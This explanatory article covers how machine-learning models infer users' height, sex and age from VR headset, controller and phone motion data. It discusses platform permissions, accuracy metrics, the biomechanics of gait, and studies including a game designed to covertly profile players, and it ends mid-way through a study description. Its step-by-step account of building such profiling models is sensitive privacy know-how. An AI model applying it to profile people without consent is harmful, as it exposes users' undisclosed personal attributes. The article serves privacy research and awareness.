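# Inferring gender, age and height from motion and body-sensor data in virtual reality and mobile apps

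## What do the sensors record, and who receives the data?

Virtual-reality headsets, smartphones and smartwatches measure how their users move. A headset must track the wearer's head to draw the right view, and a watch must register the swing of an arm to count steps. Apps receive much of this data, which contains more information than they need. A headset sits higher above the floor on a tall person than on a short one, and men and women, or children and adults, move somewhat differently on average. A machine-learning model can use these differences to estimate a user's height, sex or gender, age and other characteristics that the user never disclosed. Researchers call this attribute inference, or profiling.

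In 1977 the psychologists James Cutting and Lynn Kozlowski taped reflective material to the bodies of six people, filmed them, and raised the contrast of the television picture until only moving points of light remained. Viewers could tell the people's sex from the points alone with up to 63% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023) describe the experiment in *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*.

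Consumer hardware has mainly made motion data easier to collect. Laboratories once had to recruit every participant and film them under controlled conditions. Now a headset can record good-quality movement data in its owner's living room, and some owners upload the recordings. In *SoK*, Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on motion privacy in extended reality (virtual, augmented and mixed reality). They found 34 relevant papers from before August 2022 and 100 from the four years after. One dataset in that research contains recordings of 105,000 people, all from public uploads.

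### The motion streams

A basic virtual-reality system tracks three objects: the headset and two hand-held controllers. For each, it measures a position, which takes three numbers (left-right, up-down, forward-back), and a rotation, which software usually stores as four numbers called a quaternion. That makes seven values per object and 21 per reading. Systems typically take between 60 and 144 readings a second, according to Nair and colleagues, so the device produces between 1,260 and 3,024 numbers every second. A three-minute song in a rhythm game produces at least 226,000. This continuous record is the motion stream, also called telemetry.

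Newer headsets measure a good deal more. Jarin, Figueira and colleagues (2026), in *VR ProfiLens*, worked with a Meta Quest Pro and divided its output into four sensor groups:

- Body motion covers the position and rotation of the headset and controllers, plus the speed at which each controller travels and turns.
- Hand joints are the position and rotation of 26 points on each hand, which cameras on the headset can follow without any controller.
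- Facial expression consists of 64 values, each for one small movement such as a raised brow or a puffed cheek.
- Eye gaze gives the position and rotation of each eye.

Counted per reading, body motion comes to 33 numbers and the two hands to 364.

The inertial sensor in a phone or watch combines an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes, with a gyroscope, which measures the rate of rotation around the same axes. Neither measures position. Software can estimate position by adding up the accelerations over time, but small errors accumulate, and within seconds the estimate drifts far from the true position. A phone in a pocket therefore records the rhythm and force of its owner's steps, but does not directly measure how far the pocket is from the floor. By contrast, a headset's vertical position is close to a direct measurement of the wearer's height when the wearer stands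 upright and the system knows where the floor is.

### Abstracted sensor data

Headsets rely heavily on cameras, but apps generally do not receive the images. System software converts them into positions, joint angles and expression values, usually called abstracted sensor data, and passes these to the apps.

Meta's *Natural Facial Expressions Privacy Notice* (2025) describes how the Quest Pro tracks facial movement. Inward-facing cameras photograph the wearer's face. Software on the headset uses the photographs to estimate how the face is moving, then deletes the photographs. An app that has the user's permission receives only the estimates. Each estimate is a number between 0 and 1, according to Meta's developer documentation, the *Movement SDK OpenXR API Reference*. For a movement such as dropping the jaw, 0 means no movement and 1 means the full movement.

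Abstraction removes the photograph, including skin colour, facial features and the room in the background, but keeps the geometry and timing that attribute inference uses. Meta's body tracker, for example, gives apps the positions of 70 joints, 18 for the body and 52 for the hands. One of its functions returns the user's skeleton in a standard pose with the arms stretched out. Meta notes that developers can use this function to query the skeleton's scale and proportions, which the system recalibrates as it tracks. An app that calls it therefore gets an estimate of the user's build without having to train an inference model.

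The separation between abstracted and raw data has also weakened. Road to VR's *Quest Devs Can Now Publish Apps That Use the Headset's Cameras* reports that Quest apps can now get images from the headset's cameras, at up to 1280 by 960 pixels and 30 frames a second. In Apple's *Meet ARKit for spatial computing* (2023), which introduced developers to the Vision Pro headset, the speakers promised that apps would never receive camera frames, but Apple now lists camera frames among the data that its ARKit software can provide. Camera images raise their own privacy problems, but the studies of attribute inference from movement cover only what the abstracted values reveal.

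### Inference and identification

Attribute inference means estimating traits such as gender, age or height from a recording, while identification means recognising the individual who produced it. For example, someone could infer that an unknown player is a woman of about thirty without knowing who she is. Matching two anonymous accounts to the same player is identification, even if it reveals nothing else about the player.

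Identifying a person and inferring their attributes are technically similar. A model trained to output a participant's number can be retrained to infer gender by replacing the numbers with "male" and "female", and Ibragimov and colleagues point out that the rest of the setup can often stay the same. An attacker needs an earlier recording of a person to identify them, but can infer their attributes with a model trained on recordings of other people whose attributes are known. The attacker can therefore profile a user who has no history on any platform, even though they can't identify that user.

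Researchers have paid far more attention to recognizing individuals than to inferring their demographic characteristics. Of the 62 attack papers that Ibragimov and colleagues classified, 49 study recognition and eight study demographic characteristics. Nair and colleagues cite a 2020 laboratory study in which a model identified the right person out of 511 with 95% accuracy, and a later one that achieved 94.3% accuracy among more than 55,000 players of the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. These figures don't measure how well a model can infer age or sex.

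### From the headset to strangers

The device maker has access to the most detailed data, since its software handles the readings before any other software can blur or withhold them, though it does not necessarily keep them. Road to VR's *Here's What Meta Says About Camera Privacy on Quest & Quest Pro* quotes a Meta policy under which the company collects the headset's position, the speed of controller movements, changes in orientation and, if the user has turned on hand tracking, the estimated size of the hands. Facial-expression values normally stay on the headset, but Meta may process them on its servers to animate an avatar in a multiplayer session, and crash logs can contain recent values. By contrast, the eye and hand measurements that the Vision Pro makes during set-up do not leave the device, according to Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025).

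The app then receives whichever streams the platform releases to it. Any company whose code runs inside the app with the same access may receive them too; Jarin and colleagues give Unity, the maker of a widely used game engine, as an example. Once the app has the data, the platform relies on contracts and policies rather than technical control. Meta limits by policy what developers may do with facial-expression data, but states that it does not control how a third-party app uses, stores or shares them. It says the same about hand and body data in its notice for shared headsets at work.

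In a multiplayer game, the app sends the motion stream to a server, which forwards it to every other player in the same virtual space because their devices need it to make the avatar move. Each of those devices therefore holds a copy, which may have been compressed or simplified on the way. Nair and colleagues therefore treat a fellow player as the weakest possible attacker, and reason that whatever works with the data a fellow player receives should usually work for the server, the app and the device maker as well. A player can also film an avatar on the screen and use software to estimate where its joints are, although such footage tends to be short, partly hidden or shot from a poor angle. Changing avatar or username helps little against either method, because the new avatar still moves like its owner.

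Some recordings are made public. Players who want to compete on BeatLeader, an independent leaderboard for *Beat Saber*, install an extension to the game. After each song, the extension uploads their score and a replay file containing their head and hand movements. BeatLeader publishes the replays so that others can check that the scores are genuine. By 2023 it had collected more than four million scores, and Nair and colleagues used its replays in their study of about a thousand players. The players chose to join BeatLeader, but probably few of them thought of their replays as information about their bodies.

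Ibragimov and colleagues observe that data quality and accountability decline together along this chain. A device maker receives all the data, but it is a known company with a reputation to protect and regulators to answer to. Someone who downloads an old replay gets only what the file preserves, possibly at a lower sampling rate and without hand or gaze data, and nobody may ever learn who they were or what they did with the data.

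### How platforms control access

Headset apps can get data from all four sensor groups through OpenXR, a common set of functions that works across makes of headset. Khronos, the industry consortium that publishes OpenXR, defines it as the interface between an application and the runtime, the system software that operates the headset. Whether a function returns data without the user's consent depends on the headset's platform.

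Meta's Quest headsets run a version of Android and use its permission system. A developer lists the data an app wants in a file called the manifest. For permissions that Android classes as "dangerous", which include face and eye tracking on Quest, the app must also ask the user for permission. Body tracking needs a manifest entry, but the user sees no prompt and doesn't have to agree. Hand tracking also needs an entry, and the user must have enabled it on the device, according to Meta's guide for mobile developers. Body tracking data is therefore less protected than face tracking data, although it is a better source for inferring a user's height.

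These rules cover apps that run on the headset itself. Many people use a Quest as a display for a more powerful PC, through a connection Meta calls Link. Meta states that the Android permissions do not apply to apps that run on the PC.

PC users often get their apps from SteamVR, the virtual-reality platform of the games company Valve, which offers more than 7,000 of them. Jarin and colleagues inspected 20 popular apps from SteamVR and the Quest store by hand. The SteamVR apps asked for no permission at runtime, and their privacy policies did not disclose the collection of sensor data. The Quest apps disclosed more, though unevenly. Rhythm games declared only body motion and social apps declared all four groups of data, which fits what each does, but the remote-desktop app Virtual Desktop also listed face and eye tracking, and several apps named marketing or advertising among their purposes.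 A sample of 20 apps is too small to show how common these practices are.

Google's newer Android XR has stricter requirements for developers. Google's *Understand permissions for XR* classes eye, face and hand tracking as dangerous, along with data about the user's surroundings, so an app has to request each one while it runs. Google offers two levels of eye tracking, a coarse estimate that is enough to animate an avatar and a fine one for apps that need precision. Google's *ManifestPermission* also classes head tracking as dangerous, a protection few other platforms offer, but it exempts OpenXR apps that run in a full-space mode Google calls unmanaged. Immersive games built directly on OpenXR are likely to use that mode, so the exemption probably covers many apps like those in the research.

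On the Vision Pro, which runs visionOS, Apple restricts gaze data most strictly. Users select things by looking at them, but Apple does not share the eye input with apps or websites. An app needs the user's permission to receive data on the structure and movements of the hands, which includes their approximate size and shape. Apps receive ARKit data only when they take over the whole space rather than share the view with other apps. They can then query the headset's position and orientation, which Apple's *WorldTrackingProvider* documentation describes as live data, and those of accessories the person is using.

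Overall, the platforms protect data about faces and eyes most carefully and data about head position least. Yet attacks in the literature use head movement more than any other data, in 40 of the 62 attack papers that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed. Head position is less protected because a fully immersive app needs it to draw every frame, and a user who refused to share it would see nothing useful. A permission prompt could therefore inform people about this data but could hardly offer them a real choice.

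Phones raise a similar difficulty, and their rules depend partly on how often an app reads the sensors. Google introduced a limit with Android 12 in 2021. Apps built for that version or later can read the accelerometer and gyroscope up to 200 times a second without any permission. For higher rates, the developer must add an entry to the app's manifest, but the user still sees no prompt. People walk at roughly two steps a second, so the limit still allows about a hundred readings per step, which is enough to record a gait, though it may make fast vibrations harder to pick up. Since iOS 13 in 2019, Apple has required web pages in the iPhone's Safari browser to ask the user before reading the motion sensors.

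### How to read the results

To infer an attribute from a motion stream, an attacker needs a machine-learning model trained for that purpose, called an attack model. The model learns which patterns go with which attribute from recordings of people whose attributes are known, and the attacker then applies it to new users. Predicting a category, such as male or female, is called classification, while predicting a quantity, such as height in centimetres, is called regression. Age prediction can be either, since a model can estimate age in years or only whether someone is over or under 30. Studies of sex or gender nearly always use two categories taken from participants' own answers, and many, including the one by Jarin and colleagues, treat sex and gender as the same thing.

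The simplest score for classification is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a model has to classify 50 women and 50 men, with this result:

| | Model answers "woman" | Model answers "man" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 women | 40 | 10 |
| 50 men | 20 | 30 |

A model that correctly classifies 40 of 50 women and 30 of 50 men is 70% accurate, 20 points above the roughly 50% expected from random guessing (the chance level). The chance level depends on the mix of people tested and the number of possible answers. Among 90 men and 10 women, a program that always answers "man" is 90% accurate without having learned anything. Ibragimov and colleagues note that 50% accuracy is worthless with two candidates, whereas the chance level for recognising one person among 55,000 is about 0.0018%.

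Many studies report the F1 score instead, which combines two other measures. Precision is the share of the model's "woman" answers that are correct, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of actual women whom the model finds, 40 out of 50, or 80%. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

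An F1 of 73% and an accuracy of 70% thus describe the same performance, but they have different chance levels. In a group that is half women, a program that always answered "woman" would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 67% without any skill. Averaging the F1 scores for both categories corrects this, because the program's F1 for "man" is zero and the average falls to 33%. Interpreting an F1 score therefore requires knowing which version was used and the proportions of women and men in the group.

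Researchers usually judge a regression model by the size of its errors, or by the share of its estimates that fall within some margin. Jarin and colleagues accept a height estimate that is within 5 cm of the truth. If heights in a mixed group of adults follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm, which is about right, guessing the average for everyone would meet that standard for 38% of people. A model therefore has to beat 38% before its height estimates are meaningful.

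## How does a model recover height, sex and age from movement?

### Height from a standing user

Of the three attributes, height is the easiest to recover, because a headset comes close to measuring it. The display sits in front of the wearer's eyes, so the headset's vertical position is roughly the wearer's eye level. Adding the distance from the eyes to the top of the head gives the wearer's stature:

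stature ≈ headset height above the floor + eye-to-crown distance

If a headset is 161 cm above the floor and the wearer's eyes are 11 cm below the crown, a plausible distance for an adult, the estimated height is 172 cm. An attacker does not know the exact eye-to-crown distance, but it varies far less between adults than height does, so using one value for everyone adds little error. Thick soles, a slouch or a badly set floor level can each shift the estimate by a few centimetres. More readings do not remove these errors, because they often last for a whole session.

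The formula fails when the user is not standing. If the same person sits on a chair, their eyes might be 120 cm above the floor, and the formula would give 131 cm, the height of a primary-school child. Crouching has the same effect for a shorter time, as when *Beat Saber* players duck to avoid oncoming virtual walls. A model can allow for brief crouches by using the highest headset position over a period instead of the average, although a jump will then inflate the estimate. If the user sits for the whole session, no reading shows their standing height. Jarin and colleagues found that height is harder to infer in apps where people sit or lean forward than in those where they stand.

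A model can also estimate height from the controllers. When a player stretches both arms out sideways, the distance between the controllers approximates their arm span, which in most adults is close to their height. A game that prompts this movement can therefore reveal something about a player's height even if they are sitting down.

A model trained on enough recordings from people of known height can learn, without any of these formulas, how headset and controller positions relate to height, including the typical distance from the eyes to the top of the head.

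### Height as a proxy for sex

Men are taller than women on average, so a model that can estimate height can also make a fair guess at sex, using height as a proxy.

The simplest such model classifies everyone above a single height cut-off as a man and everyone below it as a woman. Suppose a group has equal numbers of men and women, men's heights average m1 and women's m2, and both follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, s. The best cut-off is halfway between the averages, where the two curves cross. Moving it either way would lose more correct answers in one group than it gained in the other.

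The men's average lies (m1 − m2)/2 above this cut-off, or (m1 − m2)/2s standard deviations. The share of men whom the model classifies correctly is therefore

accuracy = Φ((m1 − m2) / 2s)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. By symmetry, the same share of women falls below the cut-off, so the formula gives the accuracy for the whole group.

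If men average 175 cm and women 162 cm, both with a standard deviation of 7 cm, a cut-off halfway between the averages, at 168.5 cm, classifies sex with an accuracy of Φ(13/14) = Φ(0.93), or about 82%. These are round figures for illustration, and real averages differ between countries. A program can thus classify about four people in five correctly from a single height measurement, without any data on how they move.

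Errors in the height estimate reduce this figure. If the errors are independent of true height and have a standard deviation of 5 cm, the spread of the estimates grows from 7 cm to √(7² + 5²) = 8.6 cm, and the accuracy falls to about 78%.

The ratio of men to women also affects accuracy. In a group of 80 men and 20 women, labelling everyone a man is 80% accurate. A model that uses height can reach 88% by lowering its cut-off to about 163 cm, but it then classifies only 57% of the women correctly, compared with 82% when the groups were equal. Nair and colleagues balanced the two classes before training and testing because more than 80% of the players they surveyed were male.

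### How men and women move

Movement carries information about sex beyond height, partly because body shape affects how people move. *Motion information plays only a secondary role in sex identification* (Bobbert, Lemmens and Groeneveld, 2023) cites earlier research which found that, on average, men take longer strides than women and fewer per minute. Men also tend to hold their elbows farther from the body, and some researchers argue that men's shoulders sway more from side to side and their hips less.

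Cutting, Proffitt and Kozlowski (1978), in *A Biomechanical Invariant for Gait Perception*, looked for a single physical cause of such differences. When people walk, their shoulders and hips turn in opposite directions, each by about ten degrees. The shoulder joints move through a longer arc in people with broader shoulders, so their torsos appear to twist more from the side.

The researchers tested this idea on recordings of seven men and seven women of roughly the same height and weight. The men's shoulders were 3.6 cm broader on average. The researchers traced the position of the shoulder, hip and front ankle on the screen at each step and measured how much the angle between them changed. It changed by 17.8 degrees for the men and 9.3 degrees for the women. One woman kept her arms still at her sides, and her torso barely twisted. Viewers did no better than chance at judging her sex. Walking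 speed and relative stride length had little to do with how viewers classified the walkers.

Cutting and colleagues preferred a more general measure, which they called the centre of moment. Imagine a line from each shoulder to the opposite hip. The two lines cross at a point in the torso, and the researchers proposed that all the body's movement in walking occurs around this point. The broader the shoulders are relative to the hips, the lower it lies. Its distance below the shoulders, as a share of torso length, is

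shoulder width / (shoulder width + hip width)

The average was 0.52 for the men and 0.49 for the women. This small difference in build affects how the whole body moves, which may be why viewers could judge a walker's sex from many different combinations of points.

### What viewers could tell from points of light

In *Recognizing the sex of a walker from a dynamic point-light display* (Kozlowski and Cutting, 1977), viewers judged sex from moving points of light with 63% accuracy, but those who saw four still images of each walker scored only 46%, about the same as guessing. Viewers generally did worse when the walkers changed their speed or the swing of their arms. Lights on the upper body helped more than lights on the legs, although two lights on the ankles were enough for viewers to beat chance.

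*Temporal and spatial factors in gait perception that influence gender recognition* (Barclay, Cutting and Kozlowski, 1978) found that viewers also needed to see roughly two step cycles to recognize a walker's gender. A step cycle runs from one landing of a foot to the next landing of the same foot. In the study, 1.6 seconds of walking was too short and 2.7 seconds was plenty.

Papers on virtual reality often follow this result with a higher accuracy, 79%, from Pollick and colleagues (2005). Nair and colleagues describe it as the accuracy that Pollick's team achieved with statistical features, as does *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion* (2023), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. But Pollick's slides for a *FIMS faculty lecture* describe the 79% as a theoretical ideal. It is the score that a perfect observer could reach using only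 the centre of moment, which Pollick and colleagues calculated from databases of body measurements. Across 21 experiments, human viewers were right 66% of the time.

The psychologists' result fits the formula used for height. According to the slides, the average man and woman are 1.6 standard deviations apart in their centre of moment, so the formula gives Φ(1.6/2) = 79%. In the height example, the averages were 13/7 = 1.9 standard deviations apart. Height may therefore be a better clue to sex than the torso measure the psychologists singled out, and a headset captures height far more directly.

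Bobbert and colleagues question whether viewers rely on motion at all. They point out that the still images in the 1977 experiment were blurred patches, and that only one of the 20 observers guessed at first sight that they showed people. For their own experiments, they selected six men and six women from motion-capture data that other researchers had collected, and showed them from the front as separate points or as stick figures made by joining the points. In still images, 209 observers identified the walkers' sex with 63% accuracy from separate points and 70% from stick figures. In a second experiment, 273 observers scored 73% with moving stick figures. Those who saw the moving figures first then scored 74% on the stills.

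Bobbert and colleagues concluded that motion mainly helped the observers understand what the points represented, and that nearly all the information they could use after that came from body shape. Observers who said they had looked only at the shoulders scored 77%, compared with 69% for the others. However, the researchers had chosen men and women who walked at the same speed and step rate. This removed two known sex differences in gait, so motion can probably add more when people walk naturally than it did in this experiment.

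Other experiments produced weaker results. In *Action and Emotion Recognition from Point Light Displays*, viewers nearly always recognised whether a figure was walking, jumping or kicking, but they scored only 7.5 percentage points above chance at identifying its gender. Machines may do better than people. Nair and colleagues report that *Gender Perception From Gait* (Sarangi and colleagues, 2020) and other studies reached accuracies of 83% or more with machine learning.

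None of these figures predicts how well a model will do with headset data. A basic headset system tracks three points, while the early experiments used eight or more, and it does not track the shoulders and hips, where lights helped viewers most. But a headset records true size in metres, which the films did not. In the recordings that Cutting and colleagues analysed, the camera setup even made the men look 8% smaller than the women. Jarin and colleagues found that the headset's maximum height was one of the most useful features for inferring gender in several kinds of app.

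### How movement changes with age

Height alone separates most young children from adults. *Adult2Child* (Dong, Paryani and colleagues, 2017) gives the average height of children aged five to nine as 122 cm, 40 cm below the women's average in the example above. But many teenagers are as tall as adults, and height hardly changes between the ages of 20 and 50. To estimate age in these groups, a model has to use other signals, such as how people move.

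Children and adults move differently partly because they differ in size. When a person jumps, gravity sets the acceleration in the air, and the distance they travel is proportional to the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time. If the body is scaled by a factor L, the distance also scales by L, and because gravity stays the same, the time scales by √L. For a child of 122 cm and an adult of 175 cm, L is 0.70 and √L is 0.83. The child should therefore take about 17% less time over the same movement and repeat it about 20% more often.

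Measurements fit this prediction quite well. *Quantifying Differences between Child and Adult Motion based on Gait Features* (Aloba, Luc and colleagues, 2019) used a Microsoft Kinect, a camera that tracks the body's joints, to record ten children aged five to nine and ten adults aged 19 to 32 as they walked and ran in place. The children averaged 203 steps a minute, 22% more than the adults' 166. Step width and height did not differ significantly. The close match may be partly luck, because the groups were small and the rule applies most strictly to movements that gravity controls, such as jumps.

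Activity affected step rate much more than age did. Across both groups, the step rate averaged 99 a minute for walking and 243 for running as fast as possible. A model that relied on step rate without accounting for activity could easily mistake a hurried adult for a child.

To test how much of the difference comes from size, Dong and colleagues altered recordings of adults according to the √L rule, shrinking the movements and speeding them up. They showed people these recordings as points of light, along with unaltered recordings of adults and children. Viewers judged the mover to be a child more often in the altered recordings than in the unaltered adult ones, but less often than in the recordings of real children. Size therefore explains only part of what makes a movement look childlike.

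Jain, Anthony and colleagues (2016), in *Is the Motion of a Child Perceivably Different from the Motion of an Adult?*, tested whether viewers could tell children from adults without seeing differences in overall height. They recorded four men aged 22 to 32 and four children aged five to nine performing six actions, including walking, waving and jumping jacks, and scaled the recordings so that everyone appeared equally tall. Then 24 viewers judged whether each of the 48 clips showed a child or an adult. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The viewers were right 66% of the time, according to Nair and colleagues, and about 70% of the time for running and walking, according to Aloba and colleagues.

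Jain and colleagues found that viewers were more likely to mistake a child for an adult if the child's movements were well coordinated, which suggests that viewers used coordination to judge age. The study had only eight performers, so one unusually coordinated child could have noticeably affected the result.

Software can separate very young children from adults more reliably. Aloba and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a simple classifier distinguished children aged three to five from adults by their gait, with 93% to 95% accuracy. They also cite a study of people aged 10 to 79 in which walking speed and step length decreased with age.

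Hand tremor might also be a sign of age. A headset system that takes at least 60 readings a second could register a tremor of about ten cycles a second if its tracking is precise enough, but none of these experiments tested this.

### From sensor readings to a prediction

Training an attack model requires recordings labeled with each person's attributes. Researchers usually collect these labels with a questionnaire. Jarin and colleagues recorded each of their 20 participants for five to six minutes per app and sensor group, then surveyed them. A company could instead use recordings of customers who have already stated their age or gender, for example in an account profile.

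The next step is to cut each recording into windows, short stretches of equal length that serve as the model's examples. Shorter windows provide more examples, but each may contain only part of a movement. Jarin and colleagues used one-second windows, which are too short to contain a full step cycle at a normal walking pace, about 1.2 seconds. This hardly matters for height, which a single reading taken while the person stands upright can reveal, but it makes the rhythm of a person's movements harder to detect.

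The attacker can then summarise each window with a few statistics, called features. Jarin and colleagues calculated the maximum, minimum, mean, median and standard deviation of every value in the window. To see how this works, take five successive readings of a headset's height in metres, although a real window would contain at least 60:

1.58, 1.60, 1.61, 1.60, 1.56

The five statistics are:

| Maximum | Minimum | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
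|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.61 | 1.56 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 0.02 |

The maximum and median of head height partly indicate how tall the user is, and the standard deviation measures how much the head moved up and down. Five statistics for each of the 33 body-motion values give 165 features per one-second window, down from 1,980 numbers at 60 readings a second.

A decision tree is a common way to turn the features into a prediction. It is a series of yes-or-no questions that the training software selects because they separate the labelled examples well. The first might be whether the maximum headset height is above 1.575 m, which is the 168.5 cm cut-off from the height example minus 11 cm for the distance from eyes to crown. The window above has a maximum of 1.61 m, so it takes the "yes" branch. The next question might be about the distance between the controllers, and another about how quickly the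 right one turned. Each path ends in a group of similar training windows. If 70% of the training windows in the group this window reaches came from men, the tree gives it a score of 0.7 for "man".

A single tree tends to fit its training data too closely, so researchers combine many into a tree ensemble. In a random forest, the software trains each tree on a different random sample of examples, chooses each question from a random subset of the features, and combines the trees' answers. If the trees in the example gave an average score of 0.68 for "man", the model would classify the window as a man's. In gradient boosting, the software builds the trees one after another, and each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Jarin and colleagues used both methods to predict categories such as gender, and a random forest that outputs a number to predict quantities such as height.

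That answer could well be wrong. The headset height implies a person about 172 cm tall. Assuming the averages used earlier and equal numbers of men and women, about 72% of people of that height are men and 28% are women. To do better, the model has to find differences between men and women of the same height in the 160 features that do not describe headset height.

Summary statistics discard the order of the readings. A hand that rises slowly and falls fast can produce the same five numbers as one that rises fast and falls slowly. To keep the order, an attacker can feed the readings themselves into a neural network. Nair and colleagues gave the first 1,024 readings of each *Beat Saber* recording to a Transformer, a type of neural network that processes sequences. Each reading contained 21 values, and the 1,024 readings covered between 7 and 17 seconds, depending on the headset's sampling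 rate. Such a network can learn patterns that nobody defined as features, but it usually needs more training data than a tree ensemble, and it is harder to find out which patterns it uses.

### Combining predictions about one person

An attacker usually has more than one window or recording of a user and can average the model's scores across them. Researchers therefore distinguish per-recording accuracy, the share of recordings a model classifies correctly, from per-user accuracy, the share of people it classifies correctly after combining their recordings. In a study by Nair and colleagues, averaging 100 recordings per player raised accuracy from 76.5% to 86.7% for height and from 56.5% to 63% for sex.

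These gains are limited because a model's errors about the same person are not independent. If they were, a model that classifies each recording correctly with a probability of 56.5% should be right for about 90% of people after a majority vote over 100 recordings. The actual figure was 63%. Averaging helps when a player crouches in one recording and stands in the next, but a model that relies on height will misclassify a tall woman in nearly every recording, however many are added.

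Combining recordings can therefore reduce random variation in how one person moves, but it cannot remove the overlap between groups. Even with perfect height measurements, the single cut-off from the earlier example would misclassify 18% of users.

### Why the test must use new people

An attack model's accuracy means little unless the model is tested on people who are not in its training data, which researchers call a user-disjoint test. Otherwise, the model can score well by recognising individuals and recalling their labels.

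Suppose researchers record 20 people for 300 seconds each and cut the recordings into 6,000 one-second windows. They shuffle the windows, train a model on 80% of them and test it on the rest. Each person then contributes about 240 windows to the training data and 60 to the test.

Now suppose the model has to predict something movement cannot reveal, such as whether a person was born on an even or odd day of the month, and that each group contains ten of the 20 people. One participant, born on an even day, has an eye level of 161 cm, carries her right hand low and tilts her left wrist. The model can learn to label windows with this combination "even", and it then gives the same answer when the combination appears in one of her test windows.

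If the model matches 95% of the test windows to the right person in this way and guesses the rest with 50% accuracy, its overall accuracy will be 97.5%. On 20 new people, its accuracy would be about 50%, because it has learned nothing about birthdays. This error is called leakage, because information about the test people has leaked into the training data.

The example is realistic because movement identifies people well. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion* cites a 1977 experiment with six walkers in which viewers recognised their friends from points of light with 38% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. Models trained on headset data have identified people in far larger groups with over 90% accuracy.

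Leakage is harder to notice with a real attribute such as sex, because some of the model's accuracy comes from real differences between men and women and some from recognising individuals, and a test on shuffled windows cannot separate the two. Only the real differences help an attacker profile strangers, which is the attack of most concern.

To prevent leakage, researchers split the data by person rather than by recording. Jarin and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the participants into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then repeated this until every group had been tested. With 20 participants, each model trains on about 16 people and is tested on about four new ones.

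Nair and colleagues also kept their test players out of the training data, and they set aside another group for validation. A neural network passes through its training data many times and may start to memorise them, so the researchers had to choose which version of the network to keep. They chose the one that did best on the validation players, because choosing by performance on the test players would have made the result too optimistic. They then measured the chosen version's accuracy on the test players. They repeated this procedure three to seven times for each attribute, with a new random split of the players each time.

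A user-disjoint test also depends on knowing who made each recording. If one player had two accounts, that player's recordings could end up in both the training and test data. If two siblings shared an account, half of its recordings might be labeled with the wrong age or sex. The survey by Nair and colleagues asked players about both possibilities, but someone who only downloads public replays would not have those answers.

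## What has been inferred from head and hand movement in VR?

In a laboratory, researchers can choose what people do in a headset, measure their bodies accurately and record extra data such as speech. Studies of ordinary play lack these advantages, but their data is closer to what an attacker would have.

### A game built to measure its players

For *Exploring the Privacy Risks of Adversarial VR Game Design*, Nair, Garrido and colleagues (2022) built an escape-room game to find out how much a dishonest developer could learn about players. Fifty people each played it for 10 to 20 minutes on one of three consumer headsets. The game was set in a virtual office building, and each room held a puzzle whose solution was a password. When a player said the password aloud, a researcher pressed a key to move them to the next room.

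Most of the 24 puzzles measured something about the player, but five measured nothing and helped to disguise the others. One puzzle used coloured plates from a standard colour-blindness test. Most players read "daisy", players with red-green colour blindness read "as", and either word opened the door. The researchers used the puzzles and data from the device to collect more than 25 attributes, including reaction time, the size of the player's room and the headset model.

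The game estimated height from the vertical position of the headset. The estimate was within 5 cm of the player's actual height for 76% of players and within 7 cm for 94%. Guessing the average height would be within 5 cm for about 38%. The researchers measured each player with a height gauge, so misreported heights explain little of the error.

Wingspan is harder to observe, because players rarely stretch out both arms at once. One room therefore showed four stick figures in different poses, which the player had to copy to reveal the letters of a password. One figure held its arms straight out to the sides, so the game could measure the distance between the controllers when the player copied it. The wingspan estimate was within 7 cm for 78% of players and within 12 cm for 98%. The game could not estimate the length of each arm separately, because the headset and controllers give no reliable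 centre point to measure from.

Nair and colleagues inferred gender from the player's voice, height, wingspan and the distance between the pupils, which the game obtained from the headset. Their results table gives an accuracy of 98%, which an existing voice model had already reached from speech alone. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that adding the body measurements raised accuracy to 100%, so those measurements corrected at most one player out of 50. The result shows that gender can be inferred from speech, but it provides very little evidence about what can be inferred from movement.

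The model for age used five inputs: near vision, reaction time, height, the time a player took to finish, and a score for mental sharpness. The game tested near vision by displaying a sentence in ever smaller type, and reaction time by having players press a button in response to a visual signal. The score came from puzzles, such as naming animals or counting down from 100 in sevens, adapted from the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a screening test for cognitive impairment.

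All the age estimates were within 1.5 years of the truth, which is hard to believe because inputs such as height, reaction time and eyesight vary widely among people of the same age. The researchers tested the model on people who were not in the training data, so ordinary leakage does not explain the result. However, students were overrepresented among the 50 players, and the software searched through many kinds of model and combinations of inputs. With so few people, such a search can find a combination that works well by luck.

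| Attribute | What the game used | Result | Microphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | Headset position | 94% within 7 cm | Not needed |
| Wingspan | Controller positions in a set pose | 98% within 12 cm | Not needed |
| Gender | Voice and body measurements | 98% correct | Needed |
| Age | Height and performance in puzzles | 100% within 1.5 years | Needed only for spoken answers |

None of the four needed camera images. A commercial game could replace the spoken answers with a virtual keypad, but it could not easily reproduce the eyesight test, for which the researchers asked players to remove their glasses or contact lenses.

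The players knew that the game would collect personal data, but not which attributes. Afterwards, none could correctly name more than three. Some of the same researchers have built a defence that adds noise to measurements such as height and wingspan.

### Movement without height

Tricomi, Nenna and colleagues (2023), in *You Can't Hide Behind Your Headset*, removed height from their data to see what could be inferred from movement alone. They reasoned that a headset's height can change with the wearer's shoes or posture, so a model that relies on it may fail in a later session. They replaced each position with the distance the headset or controller had moved over five readings. They also calculated how far the head rose or fell and how fast each device turned. A tall person and a short person who moved in exactly the same way would have the same values.

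In one virtual-reality experiment, 18 women and 17 men guided a virtual robot arm to pick up a bolt and place it in a box, either by pressing buttons or by taking hold of the arm and moving it. In some rounds they also added up numbers and entered the answers by pointing a controller at a virtual keyboard. The headset recorded head and controller movement 120 times a second, along with pupil size and how wide each eye was open. The researchers did not use the direction of gaze.

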